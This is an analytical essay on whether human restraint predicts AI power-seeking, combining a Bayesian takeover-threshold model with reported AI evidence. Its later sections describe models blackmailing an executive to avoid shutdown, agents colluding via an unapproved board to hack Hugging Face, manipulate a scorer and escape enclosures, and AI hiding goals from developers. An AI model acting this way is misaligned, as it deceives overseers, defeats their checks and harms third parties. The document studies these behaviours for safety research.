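People pursue their goals loosely. A man may sincerely want to get rich and still forget to open a savings account. Grace contrasts this with utility maximisation, which means always doing whatever scores highest on a single measure, given what the agent believes. She describes a range from a simple thermostat, to a thermostat that also opens and closes the windows, to a system that buys research, influences the local culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

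Humans are somewhere between the simple thermostat and the mining empire. If they pass up power partly because they are forgetful or inconsistent, a more reliable planner might take opportunities that they miss. This is a good reason to doubt that human restraint carries over to such a planner, but we also need to know whether anyone is likely to build one.

There are commercial reasons to build goal-directed systems, because a customer can give one an objective and leave it to work out the details. But Grace thinks there are also commercial reasons to stop well short of strict maximising. If a small error in the objective leads a strict maximiser to do something terrible, customers will prefer a looser system. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

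Crawford makes the same point with an example from Arbital, a website largely about alignment. A machine whose only goal is to keep a button pressed might use up the matter and energy of another star to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Crawford replies that nobody has an economic reason to build a machine that ignores such costs. Defenders answer that even a moderate system might create one that ignores them to do its work. He considers this speculation on top of speculation, and it is a weaker argument than the one about what customers want. But training can produce something other than what customers want, as LeCun's employer found when it optimised for clicks.

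A loose planner might also become stricter by correcting its own inconsistencies, but Grace doubts that this has to happen. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and decides to like them as much as pears. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so it is no more consistent than before. Grace suspects that failed repairs like this are rarer than successful ones, but isn't sure.

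Strictness matters most for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Goal Pursuit requires much less strictness, because even a forgetful person can see that money is useful and work for it.

### Survival as a built-in goal

The 2018 forum post *Against Instrumental Convergence* uses human beings differently. It mainly claims that minds rarely have features that nobody selected for. If engineers searched for a program that could run a paperclip factory, they would probably find one that ran it just well enough to pass their test. When it had nothing else to do, the program might shut down or do something unrelated, such as write Harry Potter fan fiction.

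A commenter objected that humans are not creatures picked at random. The post's author replied that evolution had selected humans for not dying, and that they seem to pursue self-preservation as a goal in itself, not as a subgoal of some other desire. People run from a tiger but often neglect remote and unlikely dangers. If they had reasoned their way to self-preservation, more intelligent people should worry more about such dangers. The author suspected that intelligence and such worry are not strongly linked, but offered no data.

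Bostrom granted that survival is usually a final goal for people, but this isn't evidence against instrumental convergence, because someone who already wants to live doesn't need to work out that living is useful. To find out whether people also value survival as a means, we would have to see whether they take more care when they have something left to do. A mother who gives up motorcycling until her children are grown seems to value her survival partly for their sake.

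The remark about remote dangers is more interesting, because instinct helps less with those and reasoning should help more. People wear seat belts and fit smoke alarms, though they also ignore many risks. This behaviour can show how well people reason about a goal they already have, but not whether they would have arrived at that goal by reasoning.

In the discussion, one commenter argued that convergence requires only an agent that works backwards from a goal to the steps that would achieve it. The author answered that a chess program does this but searches only chess moves, so its plans would never include drugging its opponent or acquiring a faster computer. Another commenter replied that such a program would still converge within chess, by repeatedly carrying out plans that help with many other plans. Human evidence therefore seems more relevant to an agent that can use money, computers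 and other people than to one that can only make chess moves.

### A test of consistency

Critics of instrumental convergence often argue that evolution made people ambitious, so a machine that didn't evolve needn't be. Defenders often argue the same way about kindness. Since both arguments rely on evolution, that alone is no reason to accept one and reject the other.

| Rule for human behaviour that evolution explains | What critics must accept | What defenders must accept |
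|---|---|---|
| Ignore it when predicting machines | Einstein's modest ambitions don't make machines any safer | Human conquest doesn't make machines any more dangerous |
| Count it when predicting machines | Presidents who cling to power and the decline of wild mammals count too | People who want moderate wealth and no control over others count too |

Someone can still treat ambition and restraint differently if she has a separate reason. A defender may say that a machine could become ambitious by reasoning about means, but that no similar reasoning would make it care about people. That is fair, but it rests on the theoretical argument, not the human record. A critic may say that developers will deliberately train machines to be restrained and won't want to make them domineering. That is also fair, but it rests on a claim about developers.

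An evolved motive also does not show that reasoning would have led to a different result. Evolution may have made people like money or rank because these were useful, just as it may have made pigeons like having options. It may also have made people considerate because bullying near equals was dangerous. In that case, restraint was useful only while bullies had something to fear.

According to Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, instrumental convergence relies too heavily on an analogy between AI and evolved organisms. This is a good criticism of anyone who treats human wars as proof of what machines will do. But it doesn't apply to Omohundro's original argument, which doesn't assume that his chess robot has an animal's fear of death.

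### Whether commercial training resembles evolution

To predict a machine's intrinsic motives, we need to know what process shapes them in place of evolution. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, expects a very similar process. He argues that natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour, and that competition between developers may make selection a dominant force in AI development. Future AI agents would then have selfish tendencies, much as animals do.

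The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. Systems vary, some last longer or lead to more successors than others, and successors inherit their features. But dog breeding meets these conditions too, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs. They argue that the result depends on who controls reproduction. Blind selection favours animals that look after themselves, whereas a breeder can get rid of any that bite. People decided what to build after GPT-4, so GPT-5 did not arise from competition in the wild.

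They claim that competition needn't favour selfishness. Air travel has grown safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because crashes drive away passengers and bring penalties from regulators. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. They don't claim that domesticated means safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed lethal machines.

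AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many more uses and even its designers don't fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genes. But they also mention that new varieties of potato often turned out to be poisonous. Growers could throw those potatoes away, but it may be harder to discard a capable machine after discovering its faults.

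In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are less reassured by domestication. Boudry quotes their objection that breeders choose animals for traits such as fur or milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, while developers choose AI for its cognitive ability. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This isn't a strong reply, because the objection is about systems that can act more widely than a chess program, which can only choose moves and so can't escape control however well it plays.

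Müller and colleagues also point out that once anyone can download and modify an AI system, many people besides its developer will choose which versions spread. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who bred different varieties for different purposes, and thinks it makes a single selfish type *less* likely. He may be right about the typical system, but one badly behaved version could do a lot of harm even if all the others were docile.

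A cleverer system might work out which traits its breeders wanted and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system would do this, but object that the argument seems circular, because the system must already be selfish to want to deceive anyone. Instrumental convergence could avoid this circularity. A system that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to hide this from developers who might retrain it, even if it didn't value its own existence. Boudry and Friederich don't consider this possibility because their paper explicitly leaves instrumental convergence out of its scope.

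Boudry later claimed that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. That assumes what is in dispute. But he and Friederich do show that commercial training needn't give machines the *intrinsic* motives that blind selection gave animals. This supports Pinker's view that human ambition is a poor guide to AI, at least where the ambition is intrinsic.

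Commercial training probably selects for some of the same traits as human society. Customers want assistants that are helpful, polite and willing to accept a refusal, and most people want the same of their neighbours. But a company that buys an agent to run its sales will also prefer one that earns money, finds ways round obstacles and finishes what it starts. The developer can get these results just by rewarding the agent for succeeding at tasks where money helps, without giving it a desire for money itself. We would expect Goal Pursuit to appear in this way.

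Whether training favours self-preservation depends on the tasks. The 2018 post gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. A version that tried to acquire more computers would have gained nothing in those games and would probably have lost to one that concentrated on playing. But the author expects an agent to learn to resist shutdown if its training includes situations in which someone may switch it off, leaving it with no reward. A commenter added that nobody can guarantee that training will exclude such situations. Long tasks make them more likely, because an interruption can make the agent fail.

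Boudry and Friederich agree that blind selection could make AI systems seek survival and dominance if the systems ever began to copy themselves and compete without human supervision. The ambitions of people and animals would then become a better guide to how machines would behave. Human restraint would carry over only to the extent that cooperation benefited the machines, which might not be much if they had little to gain from us.

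### When human evidence applies

How much we can infer about an artificial agent from human behaviour depends on several of the agent's features, and it may resemble us in some but not others.

| Feature of the agent | Human evidence applies strongly | Human evidence applies weakly | Human evidence hardly applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its values | It learns to care about things much as people do | It learns from human writing, then from rewards for completing tasks | Its goals have no connection with human values |
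| Strength of others | Many agents of similar strength can punish it | It is stronger than any person but weaker than a state | Nobody could stop it |
| Copying | It can't copy itself or replace its allies with copies | It can copy itself only with other people's permission | It copies itself freely |
| Way of planning | It pursues several goals loosely | It pursues a few goals persistently | It maximises one score, or doesn't plan at all |
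| Range of action | It uses money, tools and other people over long periods | It carries out short tasks with a few tools | It can only choose moves in a game |

Each finding about people depends on some of these features more than others. Ordinary people live peacefully in large part because others are strong enough to stop them, so their behaviour is little help in predicting an agent that nobody could stop. Presidents who face weak courts are a closer match, as are farmers and whalers dealing with animals. They still have human feelings and expect to die, so they are only a rough guide to an agent without such feelings that could copy itself.

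Evidence for Goal Realization carries over even if machines are much less similar to people, because it is about what helps an agent succeed. A machine and a doctor who both want to cure malaria need laboratories, electricity and time, however differently they think. Evidence about Goal Pursuit carries over only if the machine notices useful means and acts on them, as people do. To use human restraint as evidence against Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a critic would also have to show that what holds people back would hold back a machine strong enough to win.

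## Calculating how far the evidence should move a belief

Weakness and conscience can both stop someone from trying to take over, and an observer often can't tell which did. Simple arithmetic shows when an observer could tell them apart, and how much we should learn from seeing restraint. Nobody has measured the quantities involved, so the numbers in the two examples here are invented, except for one calculation from a published model.

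### When seizing power is worth trying

Suppose an agent rates how well its goals are going on a scale from 0 to 1. At present the rating is 0.60. A successful seizure of power would raise it to 0.95, and a failed one would reduce it to 0.05. Let *p* be the agent's chance of success and *m* the weight it gives to the harm of trying, on the same scale. The agent tries if

0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) − *m* > 0.60

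which is the same as saying that *p* must be greater than (0.55 + *m*)/0.90.

| Weight on the harm of trying (*m*) | Chance of success above which the agent tries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 0.35 or more | It never tries |

An ordinary person's chance of taking over a country might be 0.001. For a man with no concern for others, trying is then worth about 0.05, far less than the 0.60 he already has, so he doesn't try. His kind neighbour, with an *m* of 0.50, doesn't try either, so we can't tell the two apart from their behaviour. If both had a 0.90 chance of success, trying would be worth 0.86 to the indifferent man and 0.36 to the kind one, and only the indifferent man would try.

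Carlsmith considers much the same factors in a 2025 essay: how satisfied an agent is without going rogue, how much it values success, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how much it dislikes failure, and how likely it is to succeed. In one of his examples, an employee could steal $10 million from her company but would have to live on the run afterwards. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of getting away with it. With the invented ratings above, stealing would be worth 0.50 to her even if she had no scruples. She would keep her job either way, so keeping it doesn't prove that she is honest.

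Thorstad describes two kinds of misaligned agent. One gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. The other values some goal so much that achieving it outweighs the harm, which he calls rapid swamping. Both have a low *m* in this model, because *m* measures harm relative to what the agent stands to gain. An agent could therefore care about people as much as we do and still be dangerous if it cared enormously more about something else.

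### What changes the threshold

The agent's present rating of 0.60 matters as much as its conscience. One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argued that the benefits of taking over can shrink, relative to compromise, at the same time as taking over becomes easier. A very capable agent might get rich through trade and law. If that raised its present rating to 0.90, it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 0.94, even if it had no concern for harm. An *m* of 0.05 would then stop it from trying at all. Another commenter expected an AI to place almost no value on the peaceful alternatives, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. At a present rating of 0.10, an agent with no concern for harm would try if its chance of success were above about 0.06.

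Other people can sometimes change this number on purpose. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes the bargaining model of war, in which fighting gives each side a chance of winning everything in dispute, minus the losses from war, while a deal guarantees each side a share. An indifferent agent with a 0.70 chance of success values an attempt at 0.68, so it would accept an offer worth 0.70 instead of fighting. But the two sides may disagree about who would win, or may not trust each other to keep to the deal. Either problem can lead to war even when a deal would have been better for both.

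The value of the prize can vary too. Carlsmith's post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of a flourishing kingdom that somebody could take over only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. If the ruins were worth 0.50 to him, he wouldn't try even if he were certain to succeed and had no scruples.

Treating *p* and *m* as separate is also a simplification. Carlsmith points out that an agent with many easy routes to power doesn't have to accept the harm of any particular one. If it hates lying, it can look for a route that involves no lies, or none that it counts as lies. Suppose a weak agent has one plan, with an *m* of 0.40, while a stronger agent with the same values has a hundred plans, the mildest of which has an *m* of 0.05. The weak agent will never try, but the stronger one will if its mildest plan has more than a 0.67 chance of success. So greater ability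 can remove the restraint that comes from disliking certain methods, as well as from expecting to fail. It wouldn't remove the restraint that comes from disliking ruling itself, because every route leads to that.

An agent's patience also matters, because a small but permanent risk of shutdown can make cooperation much less attractive to a patient agent. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) considers an agent that earns the same reward at every step and faces a constant risk that humans will switch it off. It can remove the risk by taking over, but this brings a one-off loss of reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, cooperating is worth about 50 steps' reward and taking over is worth 99, minus the loss. The agent therefore takes over unless the loss is more than about 49 steps' reward.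 With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same risk, cooperating is worth about 9.2 steps' reward and taking over at most 9, so the agent cooperates even if taking over involves no loss.

Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted agent will choose confrontation unless strong alignment or institutions prevent it, but his model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt meant immediate shutdown and no further reward, his patient agent would need about a 51% chance of success to choose confrontation, even if the attempt had no other downside. The model therefore leaves out the risk of failure, which is the main reason ordinary people would hold back even if they had no scruples.

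### Updating on human restraint

The commenter who thought compromise might work better than conquest also argued from history that if powerful agents with different values had a convergent reason to take over by force, "we would have observed way more violent takeover attempts". The strength of this argument depends on how many attempts we should have expected.

We can calculate this with Bayes' rule. We start with our degree of belief before seeing the evidence, called the prior, and adjust it by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and a ratio near 0 nearly eliminates it.

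Take a prior of 0.5 for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, applied for now to people. The observation is that ordinary people in general show restraint. Suppose this has a probability of 0.90 if the hypothesis is true, because people with almost no chance of success wouldn't try anyway, and 0.99 if it is false. The new belief is

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.476

The evidence from billions of peaceful lives changes the belief by less than three percentage points. The commenter's argument works only if the 0.90 is much lower, and there is little reason to think so for people with a tiny *p*.

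Suppose instead that we observe general restraint among people with a real chance of taking power. This observation might have a probability of 0.20 if the hypothesis is true and 0.70 if it is false. From the same prior of 0.5, the belief falls to 0.222. The evidence is much stronger because people with a low *m* would now behave differently from people with a high *m*.

The actual record of term-limited presidents is mixed, since about half of those outside the strongest democracies tried to stay in office. If such a record is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, the belief stays at 0.5. The figure of 0.222 would apply if we found clear restraint.

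The commenter also noted that the rest of humanity doesn't share their values but hasn't violently disempowered them. This is better evidence in one respect, because the rest of humanity would certainly win, but it would gain almost nothing. If success raised the attackers' rating only from 0.60 to 0.62, even indifferent attackers would need a chance of success above 0.96, and a very small *m* would deter them.

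Another commenter in the same discussion complained that Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* had not considered how a misaligned AI would weigh the pros and cons of a takeover. Carlsmith disagreed and quoted the report, which says that it makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but that most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. That seems right, and it supports Goal Pursuit, but it gives much less support to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit because picking up a cheque hurts nobody. Carlsmith also conceded that the discussion of instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of the report.

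### Why a hundred people aren't a hundred tests

The ratio for ordinary people should not be applied again for each person we observe. The ratio is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which is a modest adjustment when applied once. But raising the unrounded ratio to the hundredth power, for one hundred people, gives about 0.00007. That would lower the belief from a prior of 0.5 to about 1 in 14,000, even though none of those people had ever had a chance of ruling anything.

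This calculation treats the people as independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning that one person showed restraint doesn't change the probability that the next person will. If the hypothesis were true, the chance that 100 ordinary people would all show restraint would then be 0.90 to the hundredth power, or about 1 in 38,000. That can't be right, because if one of them holds back because of weakness, the others very probably will too.

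The 0.90 expresses our doubt about whether weakness would hold back ordinary people in general if the hypothesis were true. The mistake is to read it as a claim that one ordinary person in ten would attempt a coup. Everyone in the sample shares that weakness, and if they all hold back for the same reason, the probability that all 100 show restraint is still about 0.90. The ratio is then still 0.91, and the belief stays at 0.476.

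The true number of independent observations may be somewhere in between. People in different societies face different laws, rivals and customs, so their behaviour might amount to, say, five independent observations. Applying the ratio five times would reduce the belief to 0.383. A large sample still helps us estimate how common restraint is, but we can't learn from it alone why people show restraint.

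The same caution applies to rulers. Presidents watch one another, and a successful attempt to stay in office in one country may encourage attempts in others. We also can't just multiply the ratio for ordinary people by the ratio for people with a real chance of power. That would reduce the belief to 0.206, but if both groups hold back because they grew up with the same customs, we would be counting part of the evidence twice.

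### Carrying the result over to AI

There are reasons both for and against applying human evidence to artificial agents, so suppose there is a one in two chance that the human result applies to AI and that otherwise the prior stands. After clear restraint among people with a real chance of power, the belief about AI is

0.5 × 0.222 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.361

The belief about people fell by 28 percentage points, and the belief about AI fell by half as much. As Tarsney remarks, a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about, and a probability of 0.361 wouldn't be much more reassuring.

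Someone might object that 0.5 is too low for the case where machines turn out to be unlike us, because they would probably lack our scruples. If she uses 0.8 instead, her belief about AI starts at 0.65 and falls to 0.511. Human restraint should still make her less worried than she was, but she ends up slightly more worried than the person in the example was before seeing any evidence.

### Which number matters most

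The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed. It uses the example of clear restraint among people with a real chance of power, where the belief about people was 0.222 and the belief about AI was 0.361.

| Input | Changed to | Belief about people | Belief about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior (0.5) | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.065 |
| | 0.9 | 0.720 | 0.810 |
| Probability of restraint if the hypothesis is true (0.20) | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.283 |
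| | 0.60 | 0.462 | 0.481 |
| Probability of restraint if it is false (0.70) | 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| | 0.95 | 0.174 | 0.337 |
| Chance that the human result applies to AI (0.5) | 0.1 | 0.222 | 0.472 |
| | 0.9 | 0.222 | 0.250 |

The prior has by far the largest effect on the final belief. Two people can agree about everything humans have done and still disagree sharply about AI because they started with different priors. More evidence of this kind would reduce their disagreement only slowly.

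Over these ranges, how far the evidence should *move* a belief about AI depends slightly more on the chance that the human result applies to AI than on any other input. If that chance is 0.1, even clear restraint among powerful people lowers the belief by less than three percentage points. For the belief about people, the most important part of the evidence is how probable restraint would be if the hypothesis were true. If powerful people would often hold back anyway, because they expected to fail or were already comfortable, their restraint is weak evidence against the hypothesis.

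To estimate that probability, we would need to find leaders who were confident they could stay in power and expected a poor life outside office. If most of them left anyway, neither weakness nor comfort would explain it, and we could infer that they gave a lot of weight to the harm of staying or disliked the idea of continuing to rule. We would learn much less from a president who leaves for a safe and pleasant retirement after the army has refused to back him.

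To estimate the chance that human results apply to AI, researchers could give people and artificial agents the same opportunity to take control of something that others share, such as a common fund, and raise the chance of success in steps from 0.1 to nearly 1. They would have to match what each participant stood to gain or lose, and the participants would have to believe the stakes were real. With the ratings used here, an indifferent agent would start trying when its chance passed 0.61, one with an *m* of 0.20 would start at 0.83, and one with an *m* above 0.35 would never start. Human restraint would be a better guide to that of artificial agents if they held back up to the same chance of success as people did, and a poor guide if they started trying at a much lower one.

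## Comparing the human evidence with the behaviour of AI systems

Some AI systems now work on a task for days and write down their reasoning as they go. Researchers can therefore watch artificial agents choose the means to their goals, and sometimes read their reasons, instead of inferring everything from people and animals. However, what they see in today's systems may not hold for stronger ones.

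### What would count as convergence in a machine

An AI system gives evidence of convergence if it seeks a generally useful means without being asked, does so across tasks with different goals, and does so because it has worked out that the means would help. Suppose one agent is translating a novel, another is designing a bridge, and both try to get more computing time than their developers gave them. This looks like convergence, but it could have other explanations. The agents may be continuing a kind of story common in the human writing they learned from. They may have taken a vague instruction such as "do whatever it takes" as permission. Or training may have rewarded agents so often for taking extra computing time that they now do it out of habit, which would be much like an intrinsic motive in a person.

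One request for more time fits all of these explanations. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the circumstances.

| Why the agent seeks extra time | If extra time couldn't help with the task | If the instructions clearly forbade it |
|---|---|---|
| It has worked out that the time would help | It loses interest | It may still take the time, if finishing matters more to it than obeying |
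| It is continuing a familiar story | It may still ask, if the story calls for it | It probably follows the new story |
| It misread a vague instruction | It may still ask | It stops |
| Training rewarded the habit | It keeps asking, at least for a while | It may still take the time |

### Tests in written scenarios

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. Its researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down and replace it. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The firm was also abandoning the goal it had given the model, so the model could serve that goal by avoiding replacement, much as Russell's robot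 has to stay switched on to fetch the coffee.

But some models also resorted to blackmail when told that their replacement would pursue the same goal. A system that cared only about the goal would have had little reason to object, since its successor could carry on the work. Imitation or an intrinsic motive explains these runs better than reasoning about means does.

The main criticism of the study is that the scenario steered the models towards blackmail. It put the affair and the shutdown plan side by side and left few other options. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 did blackmail the executive much more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55% of runs) than when it wrote that it was in a test (6.5%). That is some evidence against the idea that it resorted to blackmail only because it thought it was in a test.

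Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching a result, so if instrumental convergence comes from pursuing goals, we might expect this kind of training to strengthen it. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) compared a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training, giving it the same 76 written scenarios each time. The scenarios cover six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, running copies of itself and strategically appearing to share people's aims. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed the behaviour.

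After OLMo was trained on example answers, 25.0% of its responses did. The share rose to 38.2% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check, such as maths and code. By the end of reinforcement learning, it had fallen to 11.8%. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% at the end.

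So more training towards a goal doesn't always bring more convergence, at least in what a model writes. This is less surprising because, as Alparslan and colleagues point out, a correct answer in maths or code gives a model little direct incentive to gather resources or preserve itself, just as extra computers would have gained AlphaZero nothing on the board. The larger model scored higher than the smaller one at both stages, as Bostrom would expect, but two models are too few to show a trend.

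The measurements are also shaky. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75% of answers on average and on only 55% at the peak, little better than a coin toss. The paper gives two p-values for the same comparison between the early and final model, 0.015 and 0.009, though either would usually count as significant. The researchers also capped response length. If later versions of the model reasoned at greater length, they may have been cut off more often before describing a plan the judge could mark.

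Some of the scenarios include leading questions. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend, and the prompt includes a request for any steps that people might not notice and a question about whether the model would consider "indirect or subtle approaches". A model that suggests a few such steps may only be answering the question.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) shows how much a prompt's wording can matter. It used the same set of scenarios on another model, Qwen3-30B Instruct, and added a short line to the end of each prompt. The model showed instrumental behaviour in 81.69% of cases when the line encouraged it and in 2.82% when the line discouraged it. The higher figure isn't evidence of convergence, because the prompt invited the behaviour. The lower one fits Omohundro's claim that these tendencies appear unless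 something counteracts them, but it also fits a model that has no such tendency and does what the prompt suggests.

Written scenarios mostly test what a model says it would do, much as the questionnaires about ideal wealth record what people say they want. The best evidence of what AI agents actually do comes from an incident that nobody designed as a test of convergence.

### What the OpenAI agents were after

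In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings. Its claims about what the agents believed or wanted are based mainly on that written reasoning.

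Each agent had to attack a particular program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of these tasks are impossible, because the weakness doesn't lead to the text. Many agents concluded that their task was impossible and looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. Within hours they could work out the correct answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked, alter the records they thought it would read, and replace impossible tasks with easier ones.

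The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how they had got their answers, so they could have passed by submitting what they already had. When a means looks useful to an agent but gains it nothing, the agent's behaviour supports Goal Pursuit but not Goal Realization.

The investigators looked at the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could give several.

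| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
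| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% seemed mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% in solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive for the attack was to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. But they had AI agents do the sorting and didn't have time to check it closely. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

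### Why the agents wanted these things

Misread instructions don't explain the agents' behaviour well. The agents were told to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then did it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks. Some agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions, but that doesn't explain why the first agents started.

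The agents often treated what they sought as a means to an end. One agent, which directed hundreds of others, sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the program it had to attack, and it seemed to lose interest when they found none. Another had devised a way for agents to gather information about the scorer just as their own runs ended. When its turn came, it estimated that the group's existing cheat was over 90% likely to be good enough and that the experiment had more than a 10% chance of ruining its task, so it dropped the plan. An agent acting purely from habit would not have needed this calculation.

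Their attitude to survival was similar. Several agents ran experiments for the group that risked ending their own runs or making their own tasks impossible to pass. One hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but it believed that the scorer would disqualify it whatever it did. It concluded that its prospects were already close to zero and agreed to run the experiment. Omohundro's chess robot would likewise have no reason to resist being switched off if it couldn't win anyway, whereas most people want to live even when their projects have failed.

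This reasoning doesn't explain why the agent cared whether the others passed. Many agents shared discoveries that could no longer help their own tasks, and some wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective". Training probably explains part of this. Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, discusses the question in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*. She says that, according to OpenAI's report, the company had trained agents to work together through an approved tool, and some training runs had also rewarded attempts to escape their enclosures. Agents may also have learned to use unapproved message boards in training, which would explain why they joined this one so eagerly.

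Cotra doesn't think habit can explain the whole plan, because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training. She compares them to people, who have instincts from evolution but also a general ability to plan, which they can use to become a senator or make a million dollars. She also traces some of the agents' ideas, such as sacrifice and the collective, to the human writing they learned from. Imitation may explain how the agents described themselves, but it doesn't explain as well why they changed their plans whenever they learned something new about the scorer.

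### Cotra's broader reading

Cotra goes further than the report she helped to write. In the interview, she says the agents did many things for "broad, opportunistic, instrumental convergence-type reasons", without a clear story about how each would help them cheat. For example, she says they worked hard to get better internet access and described it as a general capability that might help the group. In a blog post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she says she had expected to find the agents stealing answers.

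Her reading is compatible with the report's view of the main motive, because an agent can care most about the scorer and still pick up login details in case they prove useful. The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or login details and the 44 that were exploring support her reading, though those figures come from the same unchecked sorting. Information about one scorer also tends to have a narrow use, like the train ticket that is good for a single journey, while internet access and login details are useful for many purposes, like money.

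A reader of her post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do that. This may well be true, but it describes agents pursuing instrumental goals. It is an alternative to the idea that the agents had turned against people, but instrumental convergence doesn't require them to.

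A better objection is that the agents' goals barely differed. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased model, nearly all had a hacking task from the same test, and they were all trying to pass. Convergence is a claim about agents with *different* final goals, so we learn little about it from agents whose goals were this similar. 1,200 copies also provide far less evidence than 1,200 independent tests of convergence would.

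Cotra says OpenAI described another agent that escaped its enclosure and cheated on a biology task, which was impossible because the agent lacked a working tool. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, finds similar behaviour, including taking resources without authorisation, in incidents reported by Hugging Face and OpenAI, by Anthropic, and by the UK's AI Security Institute. So the behaviour isn't limited to one model or company. But developers train their models in similar ways, and the biology agent was still trying to pass its task when it cheated.

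The participation rate also depends on which agents we count. Of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack took off, over 90% quickly joined in. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that used the board were at most about 6% of the total. The rest may have had tasks they could solve, or may never have found the board. Without knowing which, we can't say how often an agent of this kind would join in.

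### Amodei's objection

Six months before the incident, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* against drawing strong conclusions from the theory. According to the argument he rejects, a model trained on many kinds of task may learn to want power for its own sake, because gaining power helps with most of them, or it may work out in each new task that power would help. Either way, the argument concludes, the model would seek power in the real world at people's expense.

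Amodei calls this a vague conceptual argument that people mistake for proof. He says it assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work best, whereas researchers at Anthropic have found models to be "vastly more psychologically complex". He thinks models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from human writing, and that later training mostly selects among these instead of giving the model a wholly new goal. He adds that training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out every step from the goal alone. Turner also thinks an agent's psychology determines which effective plans it will accept.

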